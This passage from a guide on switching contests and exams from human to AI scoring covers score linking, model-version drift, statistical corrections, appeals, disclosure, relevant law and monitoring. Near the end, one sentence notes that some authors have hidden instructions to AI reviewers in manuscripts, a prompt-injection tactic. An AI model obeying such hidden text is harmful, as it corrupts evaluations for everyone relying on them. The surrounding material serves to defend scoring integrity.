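Equipercentile linking has the largest error after correction in the table, mostly because it keeps the full spread of scores. This explanation is simpler and fits the numbers better than Sunkavalli's, which is that the method overfitted to chance features of the anchors. The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180, and the models' average correlation with them was about 0.515. Regression would then give an error of 180 × √(1 − 0.515²), or 154, which is the figure for the "linear" method, so that method was probably regression. Matching the standard deviations, which keeps the full spread, would give 180 × √(2 × (1 − 0.515)), or 177, almost exactly the equipercentile figure. With equipercentile linking, the pass and fail errors also balance,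 so Nova Lite passed the right number of essays, though often the wrong ones. Equipercentile linking may therefore be the best choice for a contest that ranks human-scored and AI-scored entries together, despite its larger error.

The uncorrected models had larger errors than someone would get by giving every essay the human average without reading it. That person's error would be 180, the standard deviation of the human scores.

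It is unclear how much of the remaining error comes from the models, because the human scores have several weaknesses. The Brazilian scores came from websites where students submit practice essays for correction, not from official examiners. Each essay had only one set of human scores, with no information about who gave them, so nobody can calculate how far a second human's scores would have differed. Sunkavalli uses the American essays to make a rough estimate that a second human's error would be about 131 points. The websites may also have graded more generously than the official exam, which would make the models look too harsh.

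The 219-point spread compares the models with each other, so it doesn't depend on the human reference. The American essays, which had two trained raters each, also support the finding that uncorrected models tend to be harsh, since all eleven models scored below the raters on all four sets. On one set, with a cut score of 4 out of 6 and one rater's scores as the standard, the uncorrected models wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of all essays, while the other human rater wrongly failed 4%.

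### A new version needs a new link

A link applies to one version of an AI evaluator. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays, and the average score changed significantly in every pair.

| Change of version | Change in average score | Change in QWK (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
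| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

Severity did not change in a consistent direction, even within one model family. Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much harsher with the next. Sunkavalli had predicted that severity would change while agreement with humans stayed the same, but agreement, measured by QWK, also changed in four of the five pairs. Because the models ran on a commercial platform, some of the changes may come from the software that serves the models rather than from the models.

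If an organiser had moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between rounds, equally good essays would have scored 0.74 standard deviations lower. Linking each version separately to 100 human-scored essays removed this false decline on average, and the remaining error was no more than about 13 points in 95% of simulated cases. It is better to link each new version directly to human scores where possible, because errors accumulate when each version is linked to the one before it.

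A much smaller sample can show that scoring has changed. Sunkavalli had both versions score the same 20 essays and tested whether the average difference was zero. This detected four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point change in Opus took about 100 essays. Comparing QWK before and after was less sensitive. With 20 essays, it detected the 133-point change 77% of the time, and it couldn't show whether the new version was harsher or more lenient. The test of average differences can also be part of routine monitoring.

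Comparing an AI evaluator's old and new versions requires access to both, or at least saved scores from the old one. During the study, the provider withdrew Sonnet 4 from accounts like Sunkavalli's, so Sonnet 4 has no scores for the American essays. An organiser should therefore save the AI's scores on the anchor set while the old version is still available.

### Correcting an average

Sometimes only the average score matters. A school system may want to know whether this year's average has improved, or a company may want to know the average quality of an AI agent's work. Estimating an average is much easier than scoring each entry accurately, because errors on individual entries partly cancel out.

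Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a general method for combining many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. To estimate an average human score, it takes the average AI score on a large set of entries and adds the average gap between human and AI scores on a smaller, double-scored set:

estimate = average AI score + average of (human score − AI score)

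Suppose an AI scores 2,000 entries, with an average of 64.0 and a standard deviation of 10. On a separate random sample of 200 entries, human scores are 5.2 points higher than the AI's on average, and the gaps have a standard deviation of 7. The estimated human average for the 2,000 entries is 64.0 + 5.2, or 69.2. Its standard error combines the uncertainty from both sets:

√(7²/200 + 10²/2,000) = √(0.245 + 0.05) ≈ 0.54

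If the human scores also have a standard deviation of 10, the 200 human scores alone would give a standard error of 10/√200, or 0.71. Adding the AI scores makes the estimate about as precise as one from 339 human scores.

The 95% margin of error is about 1.1 points for the average but about 14 points for an individual entry, because adding 5.2 to every AI score does not reduce the 7-point variation in the gaps. A correction that is good enough for a report on a whole school can therefore be far too rough to decide whether one student passes.

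The basic method can also do harm. If the correlation between human and AI scores were only 0.5 and both standard deviations were still 10, the standard error would be 0.74, worse than ignoring the AI. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the AI scores a weight λ:

estimate = human average on the small set + λ × (AI average on the large set − AI average on the small set)

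A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 uses the human scores alone. Suppose the humans average 68.7 on the 200 double-scored entries and the AI averages 63.5. A weight of 1 then gives 68.7 + 0.5, or 69.2. The best weight depends on the correlation and the sizes of the two sets. In the main example, it is about 0.69, which gives an estimate of 69.0 and lowers the standard error to 0.49. With a correlation of 0.5, the best weight is about 0.45, and the standard error is 0.62 instead of 0.74.

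Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the number of human scores that the combined data are worth:

effective number = n / [1 − r² × (1 − n/N)]

Here n is the number of double-scored entries, N is the total number of entries the AI scored, and r is the correlation. With 200 double-scored entries out of 2,200 and a correlation of about 0.755, the effective number is about 415. In Arawjo's simulations, the gain became worthwhile when r² was at least 0.4, a correlation of about 0.63. Below an r² of 0.2, the AI scores were hardly worth including. Sunkavalli's models, with r² between 0.22 and 0.31 on the Brazilian essays, would have added a little.

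Arawjo recommends at least 30 randomly chosen human-scored entries per group, excluding any that the organiser used to tune the AI's prompt. Including those entries would make the correction too small, and choosing only low-confidence entries could bias it in either direction. Most versions of the method assume that earlier results don't influence which entries humans score next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes newer versions that relax this assumption.

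AI scores need correcting even when they agree closely with human scores. Arawjo simulated comparisons between equal groups using biased AI scores. On short rating scales, uncorrected scores were most likely to show a false difference when QWK was between 0.80 and 0.90. This happens because when an AI's random errors are small, a statistical test can detect even a small bias very reliably, but it can't distinguish that bias from a real difference between the groups.

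Each group in a comparison needs its own correction. Suppose students at school A deserve an average of 72 and those at school B deserve 70, but the AI scores school A 8 points too low and school B 3 points too low. Their AI averages are 64 and 67. Adding the same offset to both leaves school B ahead by 3 points, when it should be 2 points behind.

This can happen with pass rates too. Suppose an AI passes 90% of the entries that humans would pass and fails 80% of those that humans would fail. If it passes 62% of all entries, the estimated human pass rate is:

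(0.62 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.70 = 60%

The denominator measures how well the AI separates good entries from bad ones. It is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by a small denominator magnifies any error in the numerator, so a correction based on a weak evaluator can be far off. Fiedler (2026) tested this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* with AI judges that marked two language models' answers to exam questions. In biology, one judge's denominator was 0.38 for one model's answers but only 0.09 for the other's. Using a shared correction produced a confident estimate that the less accurate model was better.

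### Deciding entries near the cut

For pass-or-fail decisions, the link only has to be right at the cut score. In the first example, a human cut score of 65 corresponds to an AI score of 60 with an offset and 61.7 with linear linking. If scores follow bell curves, 66% of entries pass with human evaluators. With the AI, 73% would pass using the offset and 66% using linear linking. With either method, the AI will give many entries near the cut a different result than a human would have, so the organiser needs a rule for them.

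The most direct rule is to have humans score these entries. California's bar exam uses a similar rule with human graders. Applicants who score at least 1,390 out of 2,000 after one reading pass, and those below 1,350 fail. Different graders reread all the answers of anyone in between, and the average of the two scores determines whether the applicant passes. These limits are based on studies of how reliable the scores are, according to the State Bar of California's *California Bar Exam Grading*. An organiser could use an AI for the first reading and humans for the second.

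Under California's rule, nobody re-reads the answers of an applicant who passed by luck. That may be acceptable in a contest with a low qualifying mark. In a licensing exam, where a wrong pass can harm the public, humans should probably check answers from applicants on both sides of the passing score.

Choosing how wide to make this zone is difficult. For the 2,000 entries, the estimated human average is 69.2, the standard deviation is 10 for both evaluators and the cut score is 65. Regression suits this purpose because the aim is to predict a human's decision, and its typical error here is about 6.6 points. If the organiser sets a 5% limit, letting the AI decide only where a human would have less than a 5% chance of reaching the opposite result, humans must score every entry with a predicted score between about 54 and 76, which is 79% of entries. Raising this limit to 20% reduces the share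 to 47%. Even if the correlation between human and AI scores were 0.9, the 5% limit would send 53% of entries to humans. When the cut is close to the average, an AI with typical accuracy therefore saves less human work than organisers may expect.

The organiser can make the same decision without assuming bell curves by using an uncertainty band. *Beyond the Score* (2025) applies a method called conformal prediction to essay scoring, so that each essay gets a set of plausible scores instead of a single one. In a simple version, the organiser takes 200 double-scored entries that were not used in the linking, sorts them by the size of the gap between the human score and the linked AI score, and picks the 181st smallest gap. If this gap is 12 points, the band for each new entry runs from 12 points below its linked score to 12 points above. At least 90% of bands will contain the human score if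 the new entries resemble the 200. With a cut score of 65, an entry with a band of 68 to 92 passes, one with 38 to 62 fails, and one with 58 to 82 goes to a human.

The 90% guarantee applies to all entries together, not to each group of entrants or to the entries the AI decides. If humans score two-thirds of the entries, the errors allowed on 10% of the total could all fall in the remaining third, where they would affect 30% of entries. The organiser should separately check the error rate among the AI's own decisions.

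A third rule is that no one ends up worse off, which an organiser can use if it can't find enough human evaluators or has already made a mistake that entrants shouldn't suffer for. After technical problems disrupted its February 2025 bar exam, California counted the higher of the two scores on each written answer instead of averaging them. The State Bar of California's *Supreme Court Approves Expanding Provisional Licensure Program* (2025) also describes a statistical estimate of each failing candidate's score on one part of the exam, which counted only if it was higher than the original score.

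These remedies can change many results. Bloomberg Law's *Over 200 More California Bar Takers to Pass After New Adjustment* put the pass rate for California's February bar exam at 55.9% when the results came out. The Daily Journal's *More than 200 added to February Bar Exam pass list* (2025) reported that counting the higher reading turned more than 200 fails into passes and brought the rate to nearly 63%.

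Counting the higher of two scores also lowers the standard. In the earlier example, the entry that deserved 62 had a 23% chance of passing the cut score of 65 with one human score. Its chance is 14% if two such scores are averaged and 40% if the higher one counts. If only the AI-scored entrants get a second score, they have an advantage over equally good entrants whom a human scored once. The organiser should therefore offer a second score to everyone close to the cut, whichever evaluator scored them first.

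The rule can't work as promised in a contest with a fixed number of prizes, because raising one entrant's score can push another out of the winning places. The organiser can keep the promise only by adding prizes, so that the original winners keep theirs and anyone whose higher score would have won also gets one.

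## Telling participants and handling appeals

Linking can correct scores after a switch, but entrants may still object that the organiser changed the terms halfway through. They can reasonably expect to be told before they commit who or what will score them, to compete under the same rules as their rivals, to be given reasons for their result, and to be able to appeal to a person. Some of these expectations would still be reasonable even if the organiser proved that the AI was exactly as accurate as the human panel.

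Organisers' duty to tell participants how they will be evaluated still applies in full, because people use this information to decide whether to enter and how to prepare. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026), a blog post from England's exam regulator, describes high-stakes qualifications as a social contract. Students work for years with legitimate expectations about how examiners will assess them, and at present they expect trained humans. An organiser can change that expectation only for people who hear about the switch in time to act on it.

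The claim to equal rules still partly holds, because accurate AI scores aren't necessarily interchangeable with human ones. If the organiser shows that the two are interchangeable, entrants can't complain merely because software scored them and a person scored their rivals. They can still complain if their rivals knew about the AI and had time to prepare for it.

Entrants are also still entitled to reasons for their results. An evaluator that gets 95% of results right still gets 20 out of 400 wrong, and entrants can't tell from the accuracy figure whether theirs is one of the 20. Ofqual warns that explanations for AI marks may be unreliable or unavailable. A language model can write a plausible justification for almost any score, so the organiser should at least publish the rubric and give each entrant their score on every criterion.

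A participant's claim to a human reviewer is the hardest to defend on accuracy alone, because a different AI might find mistakes about as well as a person would. Rerunning the same AI is not enough, because models such as those Corsi and colleagues tested mostly repeat their own marks, including the errors. Participants still have a claim to a review by someone with the authority to change the result, and to a human score wherever the organiser promised one or the law requires it.

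However accurate the AI is, existing judges can also expect to know what will happen to their notes and scores, especially if the organiser wants to use them to build or tune an AI. They can expect to be able to withdraw beforehand if they object.

### The Canadian Brewing Awards

The organizers of the 2025 Canadian Brewing Awards ignored most of these claims. American Craft Beer's *The 2025 Canadian Brewing Awards Winners* (2025) reports that the competition drew more than 1,600 beers from 270 breweries and awarded medals in 47 style categories. Best Beer, the company behind the competition, was planning an app that would use AI to match drinkers with beers.

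404 Media's *What Happened When AI Came for Craft Beer* gives the fullest account. Around the third day of judging, the organisers asked judges to enter their tasting notes into a new AI-powered app instead of the usual platform. One anonymous judge said that the app turned notes into several descriptions of the beer, made judges choose from them, and then asked further questions. The judge complained that this left no real opportunity to write an evaluation.

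In April, Greg Loudon, a certified beer judge and brewery sales manager, published an open letter signed by 33 people. It accused the organisers of gathering training data for their own profit and said they had surprised more than 40 judges with the AI in the middle of the competition. According to several judges and text messages that 404 Media reviewed, Best Beer threatened Loudon with legal action. XhAle Brew Co., an Alberta brewery that had entered the competition, asked for a refund of its $565 in entry fees and for its data to be destroyed.

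There is no good evidence that the AI scored any beer or decided any medal. Poliverso's *Il concorso di birra artigianale in Canada è finito nel caos*, a repost of an article from the Italian site Red Hot Cyber, says the AI evaluated the same samples as the human judges, but gives no source. 404 Media's interviews describe only a tool for writing notes. Ob Simmonds, head of innovation at the awards, told 404 Media the aim was never to replace technical judging with AI.

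The tool could still have affected results indirectly. Having to choose between ready-made descriptions may change how a judge sees a beer, and nobody worked that way on the first two days. Most medals compare beers within one style, so the change would matter most in categories judged partly before and partly after it, and for Best in Show, which compares beers across styles. Comparing each judge's average scores before and after the change would be a sensible first check, but the organisers don't seem to have published that comparison.

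The judges may have been wrong to suspect that their notes were being used to train AI. Simmonds said Best Beer was not training its own model, and the organisers later said they had used other companies' models under privacy policies that forbade training on the notes. Even so, volunteers had reason to object to testing a commercial product without being asked. Loudon thinks AI has little place in beer, so notice would not have changed his mind, but it would have let him choose not to take part.

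At the end of September the organisers announced they were stepping away and apologised to judges and breweries for "communication gaps" and disruption. In a later email to 404 Media they maintained that the open letter had mischaracterised their goals, and said they had shelved the project partly because they couldn't assure judges that their data had been deleted, which is a question to settle before collecting any. Carroll adds in *Craft Beer Competition Derailed by AI* that the company was to return to its original founders and that the outgoing team promised to make its code public.

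### A photo contest with an AI judge from the start

Two months after Loudon's letter, the German company PRC ran a contest for portraits of people to promote its photo software, Excire. While entries were open, Digital Camera World's *This photo contest celebrates portraits of real people* reported that Excire's AI would do all the judging, entry was free, photographers could submit one image a day, and the company would not use the images to train AI.

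These terms were fair, however good or bad the judge was. PetaPixel's *These Contest-Winning Photos Were Picked By AI, Not a Person* argues that people should judge art even if an AI could do it better. A photographer who agrees can decline to enter, but the breweries and judges in Canada couldn't do that once the competition was under way.

The AI seems to have strongly favored certain kinds of photos. Digital Camera World's reviewer found two nearly identical photos in the top five, and the one with more saturation, more sharpness and deeper blacks ranked higher. The reviewer also spotted a probable AI-generated image in the top 20, which the rules banned. PetaPixel noticed strong contrast and heavy tinting throughout the final top 20, along with many young, conventionally attractive women.

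Some of that uniformity may come from the photographers. The AI scored each photo on arrival and updated a public leaderboard throughout June, so people who entered late could study which photos had scored well. Early entrants could submit again the next day, which reduced the late entrants' advantage. An organiser who wants everyone to have the same information should hide the scores until entries close.

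### How people respond to an AI evaluator

People tend to think less of feedback once they know an AI wrote it. *Same Feedback, Different Source* (Morris and Maes, 2026) cites an experiment by Nazaretsky and colleagues in which students lowered their ratings of the same feedback after learning that it came from AI. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) reports that the drop was especially clear for genuineness.

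Concealing the AI may be worse. Morris and Maes gave 148 people a coding tutorial with feedback from one language model. They randomly told participants that the feedback came from an AI, after a wait of 5 or 60 seconds, or from a human teaching assistant, after 60 seconds. People who believed the feedback came from a human spent 0.61 standard deviations longer on the tutorial than people who were told it came from an AI and waited equally long, though the difference missed the strict significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

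But 23 of the 50 people in the assistant group didn't believe the story, and their code was 0.77 standard deviations less complex than that of people who received feedback openly labelled as AI. This comparison is exploratory, because participants sorted themselves into believers and sceptics, but it is a reason not to pass off AI scores as human ones.

Disclosure doesn't always provoke hostility. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), students rated feedback written with AI assistance about as useful as other feedback and generally couldn't tell the two apart. They still wanted a person to oversee the AI-assisted feedback. An organiser who announces an AI evaluator can therefore expect more complaints even if the scores are no worse, which makes the number of complaints a poor measure of scoring quality.

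People also change what they submit, and this matters more for comparing scores. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants and finds that people present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expect an AI assessor.

| Study | Participants | Measure | AI assessor | Human assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
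| Pilot | 278 freelancers applying for a job | Self-description, from 1 (intuitive) to 7 (analytical) | 4.41 | 4.02 |
| 1 | 513 people imagining a college application | Analytical approach to tasks, from 1 to 7 | 6.00 | 5.59 |
| 3, first stage | 1,138 people describing their approach to tasks | Same scale as study 1 | 5.85 | 5.60 |
| 4 | 1,789 people applying to join a research pool | Total rank of four analytical traits among eight (10 is most analytical, 26 least) | 16 | 18 |

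Study 3 comes closest to a switch partway through. At least four days after the first stage, the same people described themselves again, and the researchers randomly chose a human or AI assessor for each. Those who had one of each averaged 6.00 with the AI and 5.52 with the human. Another group described themselves in the first stage with no assessor and averaged 5.42, so answers given to the AI were further from how people normally describe themselves.

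Goergen and colleagues also calculated that, if a job required a score above 6, 27% of participants would qualify only with the AI assessor. The switch probably doesn't account for all of these cases, because some people would cross that cutoff if they repeated the questionnaire, even with the same assessor.

Keeping a human in the process weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. In study 6, some participants learned that an AI would assess them first and a human would make the final decision. Their median total rank was 19, compared with 18 for an AI alone and 20 for a human alone. Hybrid scoring may therefore change entrants' behaviour even if a human ends up scoring their work.

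Most of these studies measured how people describe themselves rather than how well they work. In Almog and colleagues' caption experiment, which did measure work, people who expected an AI judge wrote slightly worse captions. The two findings are compatible, since people may try to produce what they think an AI would score highly and fail.

Entrants who aren't told who or what evaluates them still guess, and they adapt to what they suspect. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 job applicants at a recruitment company that hadn't said who or what assessed them. Most suspected an algorithm, and those with stronger suspicions reported adjusting their behavior slightly more (correlation 0.12).

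A better announcement can help. When participants had to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong, the difference from human assessment disappeared. But participants overcorrected when the researchers told them it was wrong to think algorithms can't handle emotion and intuition, presenting themselves as less analytical than with a human. An organiser should tell entrants what the AI scores and what double scoring has shown about it, without encouraging a particular style.

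### Announcing the switch halfway through

Suppose the organiser of the 400-entry contest announces an AI evaluator after 200 entries have arrived, and has the AI score all 400 to treat everyone alike. Only the late entrants can write for the AI, because the early ones have already submitted entries written for people. If this raises late entrants' scores by 0.26 standard deviations, the size of the first-stage difference in study 3, about 24 or 25 of the 40 winners will come from the late half.

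The early half could instead win more prizes, because late entrants' work may get worse, as the captions did, and nobody has shown that AI evaluators reward a more analytical style in general. In both cases the difference is in the work itself, so neither re-scoring nor linking can remove it.

If the organiser instead says nothing until all the entries are in, early and late entrants will have worked with the same information. That protects the comparison between them but gives none of them notice of the change. An organiser can do both only by announcing the AI before anyone starts, or by reopening the contest so that early entrants can revise their work or withdraw with a refund. Reopening is feasible for a photo contest or a hackathon, but rarely for an exam, where the organiser should finish the round with human graders and introduce the AI in the next one.

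### What the law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made by software alone if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right applies however accurate the software is, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the organiser relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

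Failing a professional exam would probably count as a significant effect under Article 22 of the GDPR, but missing out on a small photography prize probably wouldn't. A decision can still fall under Article 22 even if a human signs it. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling on credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so organisers should check the current text. The UK loosened its own version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but kept the rights to human intervention and to contest a significant decision.

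The EU AI Act treats software that evaluates learning outcomes in schools, universities and vocational training as high-risk, which will bring requirements for accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Institutions will also have to tell people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them, so this duty will probably cover hybrid scoring.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The new date for stand-alone systems, including those in education, is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirmed in July that the amendments were in force. A beer or photography contest falls outside the education category.

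England already has a stricter rule for the qualifications that Ofqual regulates, such as GCSEs and A levels. In September 2023 the regulator told exam boards and other awarding organisations that using AI as the sole marker breaks its rules. Its reasons were that the rules require human judgement in marking and that AI marking could be biased, inaccurate or opaque (Ofqual, 2024). When Ofqual updated its policy in July 2026, it said its regulatory approach remained the same, according to BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

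Better models could resolve concerns about accuracy, but they would not satisfy the requirement for human judgement. In *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, the e-Assessment Association, the professional body for digital assessment, argues for wider use of AI. It cites a project in which AI marks agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time, though the project still sent low-confidence responses to people. The requirement also covers appeals, because Ofqual defines an assessor as a person who marks or reviews marking, as Gateway Qualifications notes in *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*.

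In England and Wales, the independent body that handles student complaints can't by law review academic judgement, meaning decisions where an academic expert's opinion is essential. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) argues that AI marking may weaken universities' protection under this rule, because a student can still ask whether an expert ever formed a view of the work, which is a question of fact that the body can consider. The argument is untested but persuasive, and it gives universities a strong reason to record who or what decided each mark.

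### Designing an appeal

A person should re-score the work without seeing the first score. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) show what can happen when the reviewer does see it. They gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong mark of 5 out of 10, and told each teacher, at random, that a colleague or an AI had given the mark. In the harsh version, four of the five answers were correct, so the right mark was 8. The teachers could see which answers were correct and only had to decide whether to change the mark.

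Wonkhe reports that when teachers were shown a mark that was too harsh, their final marks were 22% further from the right answer if they thought the mark came from an AI. When the mark was too generous, the source made no difference. Appeals mostly concern marks that are too harsh, so reviewers who know that an AI gave the mark may be worse at correcting it. Hiding only the source wouldn't be enough, because reviewers can also anchor on a colleague's mark. Ofqual's *Principles of AI use in marking* notes that marking in parallel, where neither marker sees the other's result, avoids anchoring.

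Afterwards, a second person can compare the two scores and write the reasons for the final one. These reasons explain the human judgement, so the organiser shouldn't present them as an explanation of the AI's score. The reviewer should come from the panel that scored the other entries, or have trained on the same examples, so that the appeal doesn't introduce a third standard.

Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs that appeals would be "complex and difficult" to administer if AI had been the primary marker, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). One reason is that when humans re-score the work, a successful appeal may show only that they are more lenient than the AI. If the AI scores 8 points lower than humans do and the organiser hasn't corrected for it, people who appeal will gain 8 points on average, whether or not the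 AI misjudged their work. The organiser should therefore link the AI and human scores before opening appeals.

Whether an appeal can lower a score matters for grades and rankings, but hardly matters for someone who has failed a pass-or-fail exam, since a lower score is still a fail. Suppose two independent scores of the same entry each have a random error with a standard deviation of 4 points. If a re-score counts only when it is higher, an appeal raises the score by 2.3 points on average, even if neither evaluator is biased. Everyone then has a reason to appeal, and those who do gain an advantage over those who don't.

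Letting scores fall removes that advantage but deters cautious people with good cases. After a mid-round switch, it seems wrong to make entrants take that risk, because the organiser created the doubt about their scores. A better compromise is to raise a score only if the re-score is higher by more than a set margin. With a margin of 8 points, the average gain from appealing drops to 0.8 points, and about 8% of appeals succeed through chance alone. The margin would block some small but genuine corrections, so entries close to a cut score need a human score even without an appeal.

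Charging a fee for appeals discourages speculative ones, but it also keeps out people who can't afford it. Entrants whose evaluator changed after they entered should be able to appeal for free. In later rounds, when everyone has been told about the change before entering, a small fee is easier to justify if the organiser refunds it whenever an appeal changes the score.

Finally, the organiser has to decide whether an appeal should lead to re-scoring entries from people who didn't appeal. If the reviewer finds that the AI missed a page of one essay because of a bad scan, correcting that essay is enough. If the AI misread the rubric or penalised a style of writing, the organiser should re-score every entry that the fault could have affected, so that the correction also reaches people who lacked the confidence to appeal.

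Successful appeals alone can't show how widespread a fault is, because people who appeal are more likely to have had bad luck. The organiser should also send reviewers a random sample of other entries, without telling them which are appeals. Suppose 30 of the 200 AI-scored entrants appeal and reviewers score their entries 9 points higher than the AI did on average, while 60 randomly chosen entries from the other 170 score 5 points higher. If the gaps between human and AI scores have a standard deviation of 7 points, the margin of error for the 170 is about 1.4 points, so the AI's scores were clearly too low on average for people who didn't appeal. The organiser owes them a correction of about 5 points on average, or a human score.

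## Checking the AI evaluator after the switch

Appeals reveal an AI evaluator's errors slowly, and only if the people harmed complain, so the organiser also needs regular checks. Double scoring before the switch shows how the AI scored at that time, but the AI, the entries and the human auditors can all change afterwards.

### Changes to the model, its settings or the prompt

Most organisers rent a language model from a provider and send entries to an endpoint, the online address where the model runs. The provider can change what runs there without telling anyone. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent a one-letter prompt to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probability each model assigned to various replies. They found 37 suspected changes, about 0.9 per endpoint per year. At that rate, an endpoint has roughly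 a 20% chance of changing during a three-month exam season.

No provider confirmed any of these changes. Two told the researchers they couldn't share details, and two didn't reply. The researchers set a strict threshold for detecting changes, so they probably missed some smaller ones. They found none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Of the 37 changes they did find, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download. This is partly because most of the endpoints served such models, but it shows that choosing an open-weight model doesn't guarantee stability if another company runs it.

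Keeping the same model version doesn't prevent every change either. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks, even though at their peak they degraded 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

The software around a model can change too. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes three changes to Anthropic's coding product in March and April 2026. One lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium. Another, according to Anthropic, instructed the models to be less wordy, which hurt the quality of their code. The underlying models stayed the same, and customers who used them directly through the API, the interface for other companies' software, saw no change. Anthropic's tests didn't reproduce the problems at first. An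 organiser who scores entries through a finished product instead of the API is therefore exposed to changes in settings they may not be able to see.

The organiser's own staff can cause the same problem by tidying up the prompt. Sunkavalli had eleven models score essays with a reworded rubric. The rewording reversed which model was harsher in about 5% of model pairs in Portuguese and 22% in English. Some of these reversals mean little because many of the models were already close in severity. Still, even a small edit is a reason to check the scores again.

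### Retirement

Providers also withdraw models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. The company announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 September 2026 and shut it down on 30 November. An earlier version of the policy promised at least six months' notice, subject to an exception. Anthropic has deprecated most models about a year after release.

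OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews. The actual notice can be shorter. In October 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

Sixty days is enough time to re-score some old work with a replacement model, but it leaves little time to recruit human graders, double-score hundreds of entries and link the scores. Before a round starts, the organiser should check that the model will probably be available until the final appeal. Anthropic lists a tentative earliest retirement date for each active model, such as 22 September 2027 for Claude Opus 5.5. Amazon and Google set their own dates for some of the Claude models they host, so the organiser should check the schedule of the platform they use.

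An organiser who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can keep the whole system fixed, with no risk of a provider retiring the model. That seems worth the trouble for an exam that has to maintain the same pass mark for years, but probably not for a single contest.

### Changes in the entries, the entrants and the auditors

The AI's average error can change even if the AI doesn't, because the mix of entries can change. In the earlier example, the AI scored essays 2 points lower than humans did and technical reports 8 points lower. If reports grow from half of the entries to three-quarters, the average gap rises from 5 points to 6.5, and the original link undercorrects the scores on average.

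Entrants may also learn what the AI rewards. Suppose it gives 4 extra points to entries with a long introduction, which humans ignore, and the share of entries with one rises from 10% to 60%. The AI's average score would rise by 2 points without any improvement in quality. There is evidence that this can happen, but less on how often it does. The testing company Cambium Assessment noted in 2022 that some responses can get higher scores from scoring engines than they should, and that the effect varies with the question and the engine. Goergen and colleagues' experiments show that people adapt to an AI assessor before seeing any scores. Some authors have also hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts.

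Finally, the human auditors who check the AI may become harsher or more lenient. Comparing their scores with the AI's can't show whether the auditors or the AI changed. To find out, the organiser must have both the auditors and the AI re-score an anchor set, which is a fixed set of work with trusted human scores.

| What changed | AI's new scores on the anchor set | Gap between AI and human scores on live entries | Auditors' new scores on the anchor set |
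|---|---|---|---|
| Model, prompt or settings | Move | Moves | Stay the same |
| Mix of entries | Stay the same | Moves overall, but not within each type of entry | Stay the same |
| Entrants' tactics | Stay the same | AI scores rise relative to human ones, mostly on entries that use the tactic | Stay the same |
| Human auditors | Stay the same | Moves | Move |
| A fault on a few entries | Usually stay the same | Very large on those entries, almost unchanged on average | Stay the same |

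### A monitoring routine

1. Fix the model version, prompt, rubric and settings, and save a record of them with every score. The organiser should keep the prompt in their own files, because a provider can also withdraw the tools around a model. OpenAI scheduled both its stored prompts and its evaluation graders to close on 30 November 2026.
2. Have the AI re-score the anchor set on a schedule, such as once a week, and again before releasing any results. It is better to mix the anchors in with live entries over several days than to send them all at once, since some faults come and go.
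3. Send a random stream of live entries to human auditors who can't see the AI's scores. The Texas Education Agency, for example, judged its 2024 exam questions on the full random sample. Some anchors should go into the same stream, unmarked, to show whether the auditors have drifted.
4. Chart severity and agreement separately. The severity chart gives the direction and size of a shift, and the agreement chart can reveal new random errors or compression.
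5. Set the alarm level by the smallest shift that would change decisions.

Agreement also depends on how much the entries vary in quality, so the organiser should calculate it on the anchor set too, where the entries stay the same.

The organiser can choose the alarm level the same way as the limit for an equivalence test. In the earlier example with a cut score of 65, each one-point shift changes the result for about 3% of entries.

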